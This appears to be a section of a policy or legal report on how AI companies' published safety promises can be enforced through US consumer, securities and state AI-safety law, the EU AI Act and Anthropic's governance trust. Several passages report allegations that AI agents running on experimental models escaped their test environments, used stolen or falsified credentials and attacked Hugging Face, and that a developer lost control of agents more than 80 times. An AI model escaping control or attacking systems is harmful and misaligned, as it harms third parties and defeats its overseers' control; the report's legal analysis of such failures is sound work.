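Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, however, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, barring the company from repeating the deception, and it can seek heavy penalties if the company violates the order. Its remedies for a first deception narrowed further in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover customers' money.

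States have similar laws, often with penalties for a first offense. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and any one of the three is enough. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, which is a much lower standard than for ordinary fraud. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

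Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but since 2004 they must have lost money or property because of the practice. If they claim deception, they must also have relied on the deceptive statement. They can win a court order or get their money back, but not damages. Someone who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim might qualify, but the patient would not, because the patient didn't buy anything or read the claim.

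### How privacy policies became enforceable

Privacy policies are the best precedent for enforcing a promise that a company did not have to make. In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that only 14% of commercial sites told visitors anything about how they handled personal information. No general federal law required them to, and California did not require privacy policies until 2004. But once a company published a policy, the FTC treated a false statement in it as deception.

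The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The agency alleged that GeoCities had misrepresented how it would use members' information. Two years later it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had told customers it would never share their information and then tried to sell it. Neither company would have faced these charges if it had made no statements about how it would use customers' information.

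The most relevant case for AI safety is the FTC's 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly. Lilly had promised confidentiality to people who signed up for reminders to take their medicine, but an employee sent a message revealing all 669 subscribers' email addresses to one another. The disclosure was unintentional, but the FTC alleged that Lilly's promise implied it had taken appropriate steps to protect confidentiality, and that this was untrue because of poor training and oversight. An AI company that says it tests dangerous models in isolation could face the same argument if its isolation is badly run.

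The FTC has also limited companies' ability to apply a rewritten policy to information they already hold. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program, said it would not share customers' information without their consent. It then rented the information out and later changed its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information Gateway had already collected was unfair. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. This rule protects people who handed something over in reliance on the old policy. It would be much harder to apply to a policy on future AI models, because a company usually changes its rules before it releases the model.

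Companies accused of violating the resulting orders sometimes paid much more than Gateway. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over misleading statements to Safari users, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019. The orders against both companies had settled earlier privacy cases.

The US-EU Safe Harbor is further evidence of which promises an agency will enforce. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified each year to the Commerce Department that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary. The FTC brought no case over Safe Harbor until 2009, and had brought 39 by the time Europe's top court struck the arrangement down in 2015. Nearly all were against companies that claimed a certification they had let lapse or never held. Only a few, notably those against Google and Facebook, concerned whether the company had followed the principles.

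An FTC lawyer could prove a lapsed certification by checking a list, while proving that a company mishandled data takes a long investigation. If the agency treated AI promises the same way, it would mostly pursue companies that falsely claimed to have an auditor or a published policy, and would seldom examine whether companies' safeguards worked. Such cases would still be useful, particularly because the FTC can also bring them against auditors. In 2014 it alleged that TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual checks it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

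### Aspiration and puffery

Companies accused of misleading the public often reply that nobody should have taken the statement literally. Lawyers use the term "puffery" for a company's vague praise of itself, and courts do not treat it as deception. A related defense is that the statement described an aspiration.

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over violations of the company's code of conduct and its share price fell. The fund argued that the code, which the company had promoted, had misled investors. The federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected that claim. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it sets out how people should behave without claiming that everyone does. Regulations also required companies to disclose their codes, and the court did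 not want every violation to become securities fraud.

The appeals court in New York reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had stressed integrity and compliance in its code of ethics and stated in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. Regulators then found serious failings in its Medicare business. The court called the code's language "a textbook example of puffery" and found the statements in the annual reports too generic for investors to rely on.

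The same court had let a case proceed in 2014 because the company's statements were more specific. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. According to the investors' complaint, it did not tell them that the equipment was failing to stop serious pollution. The court held in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* that a company that describes its precautions in such detail can mislead investors by not disclosing that they are failing.

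AI safety policies contain both kinds of language. A commitment to develop AI responsibly is very close to Cigna's statements about integrity, while a statement that staff monitor every test of a dangerous model is closer to JinkoSolar's description of its night shift. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by making its policies vaguer, which is a drawback of enforcing promises through deception law.

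*Kasky v. Nike* shows that consumer law can cover what a company says outside its advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian suppliers with press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials that said, among other things, that the factories followed local laws on wages and safety. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It treated the statements as commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers.

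No court decided whether Nike's statements were true. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without a decision, and in 2003 Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitored factories. The precedent still applies in California, where several leading AI companies are based, and it could well cover an essay or interview about a company's safety practices. But Kasky had not claimed to have lost money, so the 2004 change in the law would bar the same suit today.

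### When a company sells shares to the public

Investors have stronger rights than customers or bystanders. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, buyers of a company's shares can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was material, the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and it caused them to lose money. If the shares trade on an efficient market, courts usually presume that buyers relied on the statement through the share price, even if they never read it. The rule applies to private companies too, but a public company has many more potential plaintiffs and a daily share price from which to calculate their losses.

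The documents for an initial public offering carry even more legal risk. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers of those shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive. Federal law gives some protection to predictions and plans that come with proper warnings, but not in initial public offerings. A company that copies its safety commitments into a registration statement thus gives investors a claim that the public never had. The puffery defense that Hewlett-Packard and Cigna used still applies, though.

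Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. An amended filing in November warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk they knew about.

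A warning can mislead if the company presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data, and kept quiet about it. Its parent company, Alphabet, meanwhile told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let investors sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company would face a similar argument if it warned that its models might escape from their test environments when it knew that some already had.

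Securities law protects the price that investors paid for their shares, and harm to anyone else counts only if it affects the share price. If a company broke a safety promise and its shares rose because it had beaten a rival to market, shareholders would have no loss to recover.

### California v. OpenAI

California is now testing deception law on AI safety claims. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The case follows a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

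The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI in fact removed safeguards during experiments, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

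The allegation that OpenAI broke an internal policy matters because it could show that the company's public assurances were untrue, much as poor training at Eli Lilly undermined its promise of confidentiality. Breaking the policy is not itself an offense under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI will probably argue that "robust" monitoring is puffery. The claim that models are in an environment they cannot easily leave is more specific, and it is the assurance the attack most directly contradicts.

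The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53, California's law requiring AI companies to follow their published safety policies. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarizes the grounds under the Unfair Competition Law as creating a nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts. The deceptive acts it lists include false statements about safety and the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials. California officials had said earlier that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but that threshold is separate from the duty to follow a policy.

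The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, because a public nuisance is, roughly, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. If California won on nuisance alone, we would learn little about whether safety promises are enforceable.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An official with subpoena power can find breaches that outsiders cannot see. This power has limits, as the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

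The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order repayment of money and surrender of profits, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The deception claim could therefore be the expensive one if the state can show that the safety statements were false and reached many people.

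OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point would be a weak defense to a deception claim, since other companies' problems do not make OpenAI's statements accurate. It is more relevant to an unfairness claim, where a court may ask what precautions were reasonable.

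The case has barely begun. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer would not be due before mid-December. In late November Bonta was still explaining the suit to the public. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a newsletter accusing the company of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". Many consumer protection cases settle, so a court may never decide whether a published safety practice is a factual claim or an aspiration.

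### Other states and private groups

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its Department of Legal Affairs alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT under the state's deceptive trade practices law. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The pause may have been due more to the Hugging Face attack than to Florida's filing. Even so, a company facing a request for a court order has a reason to show the judge that it is already being careful, which can change its behavior long before any ruling.

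The four nonprofits whose complaint quotes Anthropic's filing are testing whether private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. To meet the requirement of lost money or property, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). This argument has some precedent. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. The spending must be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

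Their complaint relies much more on the companies' statements about danger than on any promise to be safe. If this approach succeeded, a company could increase its legal risk by speaking frankly about what its technology might do. Keeping a joint promise may also be risky. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit accusing four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development.

### The FTC investigation

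The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency spokesperson told CBS News that the FTC was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

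The subpoenas run to more than 50 pages each, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of the companies' privacy policies. It also plans to make executives testify. With both safety records and marketing materials, its lawyers could compare what the companies told customers with what happened inside, which is how one builds a deception case. But the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

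The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The task force cannot enforce the Accord, but Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to what the signatories say while carrying it out. A company that missed the 31 December deadline and admitted it would not have deceived anyone. But if it announced that day that it had hired an independent auditor, when it had hired none or the auditor was not independent, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to matter to customers, which should not be difficult if the company had used it to sell to banks or hospitals.

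## Laws that require companies to follow their own safety policies

Under deception law, a company that breaks its own safety policy is liable only if it also misled someone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, goes further. Since 1 January 2026, it has let the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a large AI company for not following its published policy, even if the company misled no one. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union can fine AI companies under its AI Act.

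Under the three state laws, each company writes its own policy. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", because it relies mainly on transparency.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred million billion billion), including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of them must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's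 approach to ten things:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. having outsiders assess the risks and the safeguards;
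6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organizing the company so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

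The legislature specified the topics a company must address but not what it must say about them. For example, a company must explain its approach to outside assessment, but it could presumably say that it seldom uses any.

The company must then follow the framework it wrote. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The system card that most companies already publish with each model counts as this report if it contains the required information. About every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

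SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their frameworks. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general does not have to show that the statement mattered to a customer. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exception covers only statements. A company that failed to follow its framework because it honestly misread it would still have violated SB 53, though it would probably pay a smaller penalty.

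SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but few incidents qualify. A loss of control, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). This helps explain why state officials thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. The next month, OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026).

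### Changing the framework

A company may change its framework at any time, without state approval or advance notice. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a rule, release a model that the old rule would have held back, and disclose the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old version still applied on the day of the release because it was the one on the company's website, but the statute does not settle this.

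OpenAI has promised little more than the legal minimum on changes to its safety framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, says the company will present material changes in the framework to board committees for oversight and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days.

Requiring companies to give reasons still helps, because a justification is a statement about managing catastrophic risk, and a false one could violate the ban on misleading statements. But a company that openly weakens a rule and gives its real reason faces no penalty, so SB 53 does more to deter secret breaches than to keep the rules strong.

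### Who may sue, and for how much

SB 53 as enacted sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on the violation's severity. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its framework. Some accounts give the maximum as $10 million, which was the figure in an earlier draft.

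$1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. How courts will count violations is unclear. A company that offered a model for 180 days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or 180.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so a patient whose hospital postponed surgery because of an AI-assisted cyberattack has no direct claim under the law. People who lose money may have an indirect route. California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, and in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) the California Supreme Court let customers use it to sue over violations of a banking statute that gave them no right to sue. The legislature also wrote that SB 53 does not limit existing remedies. A subscriber who lost money because a company ignored its framework could try to sue under the Unfair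 Competition Law. So could the attorney general, who might want a court order to stop the violation as well as a penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on changes. She objected that the earlier version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

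The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one modeled on SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law still improves on California's in some ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider requiring companies to publish more. No California agency has comparable power over what frameworks contain.

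Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor each year to check their compliance. The penalties are the same as New York's, and failing to have an audit is itself a violation.

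The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets rules for auditors, unlike the White House Accord. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

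The audits have weaknesses, however. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again the next year. The attorney general receives only the redacted report, which is harder to use as evidence. And the auditors check companies against "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

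### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. These apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date.

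The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must write a safety framework and a report on each such model's risks, and give both to the Commission's AI Office. A company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

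Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain to the Commission.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
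|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
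| Duty to reduce risk whatever the company's policy allows | No | No | No | Yes |

A company cannot escape the EU's AI Act by weakening its own safety framework. If the weaker framework left a serious risk uncontrolled, the company could follow it perfectly and still violate the Act. By December 2026, the Commission had held the power to impose fines for only four months, so it is too early to judge how readily it will use that power.

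### Why companies publish two documents

OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The newer document is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a safety framework it prepared under the EU Code. Its four risk categories come from the Code: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

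OpenAI says it is keeping the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond current law. The framework also uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, because a company might hesitate to promise an experimental test if skipping it once could cost $1 million. But having two documents also lets a company choose which of its promises the attorney general can enforce.

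Anthropic made the same division in December 2025. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. When it added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals in February 2026, it put them in the voluntary policy.

The most important promise that OpenAI makes only in its voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, concerns models still in development. The April 2025 version requires a model that reaches the "Critical" level to have adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. The processes in the Frontier Governance Framework cover released models, but they cover internal models only "in some cases", when those models might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, and OpenAI's clearest promise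 about such models is in the Preparedness Framework, which it does not treat as legally binding.

The split between the two documents does not always favor OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, but the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the statutory document, has no such clause. OpenAI therefore could not easily cite the clause to excuse a violation of the statutory document.

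The attorney general could also argue that both documents are binding. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. That definition fits the Preparedness Framework fairly well. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it governs releases. Even if this argument failed, the ban on misleading statements would still cover false claims about catastrophic risk in a voluntary policy.

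### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out risk tiers numbered from one to three. After publishing it, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of their system cards gave a tier in any of the four categories.

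OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It described the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This is a weak defense, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, and OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework.

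The document's wording is a better defense. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI wrote only that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it called its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement. Midas therefore needs to show more than that the tiers are missing.

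OpenAI's position is strongest on cyberattacks. Its description of tier 3 closely matches the definition of "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who knew Astra's rating could work out its tier. OpenAI promised very little on harmful manipulation, which is mostly outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

Midas has a much better case on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates how severe and probable these risks are, and reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It did not qualify either statement with "where appropriate and practicable". Midas points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The framework covers AI self-improvement, but OpenAI treats that as only one of several possible causes of loss of control.

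If OpenAI never assessed the risk of losing control of these models, it failed to follow its framework. If it made the assessment but left the results out of the system cards, it may have failed to publish the report that SB 53 requires. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI assessed the risk without using tiers and considers the safety tests in its system cards an adequate summary. The public cannot tell which is true. The answer may be in the confidential reports that OpenAI owes the EU's AI Office, and California's attorney general could demand the company's own records. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would have to pay at most $3 million.

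Midas had made a similar accusation in February, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed. It argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. But it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

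It is unclear whether an ambiguous safety policy should be read in favor of the state or the company. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which here would be the company. But they also tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favor the company.

California has not publicly taken a position on either accusation. At the end of September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of the Hugging Face investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but under other laws.

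### Whether anyone can check

Midas could spot the missing tiers because system cards are public. But outsiders can't observe most of what companies promise to do in their frameworks, and SB 53 gives officials no new power to inspect laboratories or order audits. The companies themselves write the risk summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services.

The main defense of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 contributors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that regulating too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could expose the public to serious risks. Under SB 53, the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies verify the companies' claims, and the evidence can then guide later laws. One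 contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

This is a good argument for letting companies choose their methods, but the statute does little to help the government verify the results. The attorney general must rely mainly on general investigative powers, incident reports and employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report violations. General powers can be effective, and California's investigation of OpenAI revealed many losses of control that the company had not disclosed. But that investigation followed a well-known attack, and officials would have no obvious reason to begin one after a breach that drew no attention. Ziosi and the other contributors accept that California must build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

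Audits like those in Illinois would help, provided there are people qualified to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, warned that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors do not yet exist. This is less of a problem for Illinois, whose auditors mainly check whether a company did what it said it would. They can confirm that it ran a promised test without judging whether the test was any good.

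### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Better verification helps only if frameworks contain promises definite enough to verify. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards and keep risks within "acceptable" levels, and says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. It would be hard to prove that the company had broken any of these promises.

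Under SB 53, a framework that left out one of the ten topics would not comply, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for publishing it. But a short, bland paragraph on each topic might be enough. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. It is not obvious who in California could require a particular level of detail, other than a court deciding a case that the attorney general had brought.

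New York may partly solve this problem for California. Its law calls for detail, and its new office can write regulations. If companies publish one framework for every state, as OpenAI did for California and Europe, whatever they add to satisfy New York will also become enforceable in California.

A company can also use SB 53 to make its own promises more credible. Suppose a signatory of the White House Accord promised, in the framework the law requires, to have an independent auditor check its controls every year and to publish the findings. California's attorney general could enforce that promise as long as it remained in the framework, and the company would have to publish its reasons for removing it.

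## Boards, trusts, auditors and employees as enforcers

An attorney general usually hears of a broken safety promise after something has gone wrong, but directors, outside testers and staff may learn of it in time to hold back the model. Whether they can act depends on their powers and on who can take those powers away.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the board to that purpose. Under the original design, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate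 Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

Anthropic has since gone public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares, states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. The trust holds this power through a single share that carries no claim on profits. The trustees hold no equity, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

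The trust's board majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. The trust elects only three of the seven directors outright, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which decides three more seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent before that director can join or be removed.

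Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

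Even a secure majority would give the trustees only indirect power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the share filing denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. If a planned release would break Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees could urge their directors to intervene and replace any who refused, but they could not stop the release themselves. They also might not be able to stop the company from rewriting the policy first, because the October 2024 version required the board to consult the trust about changes but not to get its approval.

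So far the trust is known for appointing directors, not for disciplining them. Two of its appointees, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust chose the directors most likely to see evidence of a breach. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

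The trustees may also struggle to judge a technical breach. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Such trustees may be well placed to tell whether executives are being honest with them, but they would need to rely on someone else to know whether a safeguard works.

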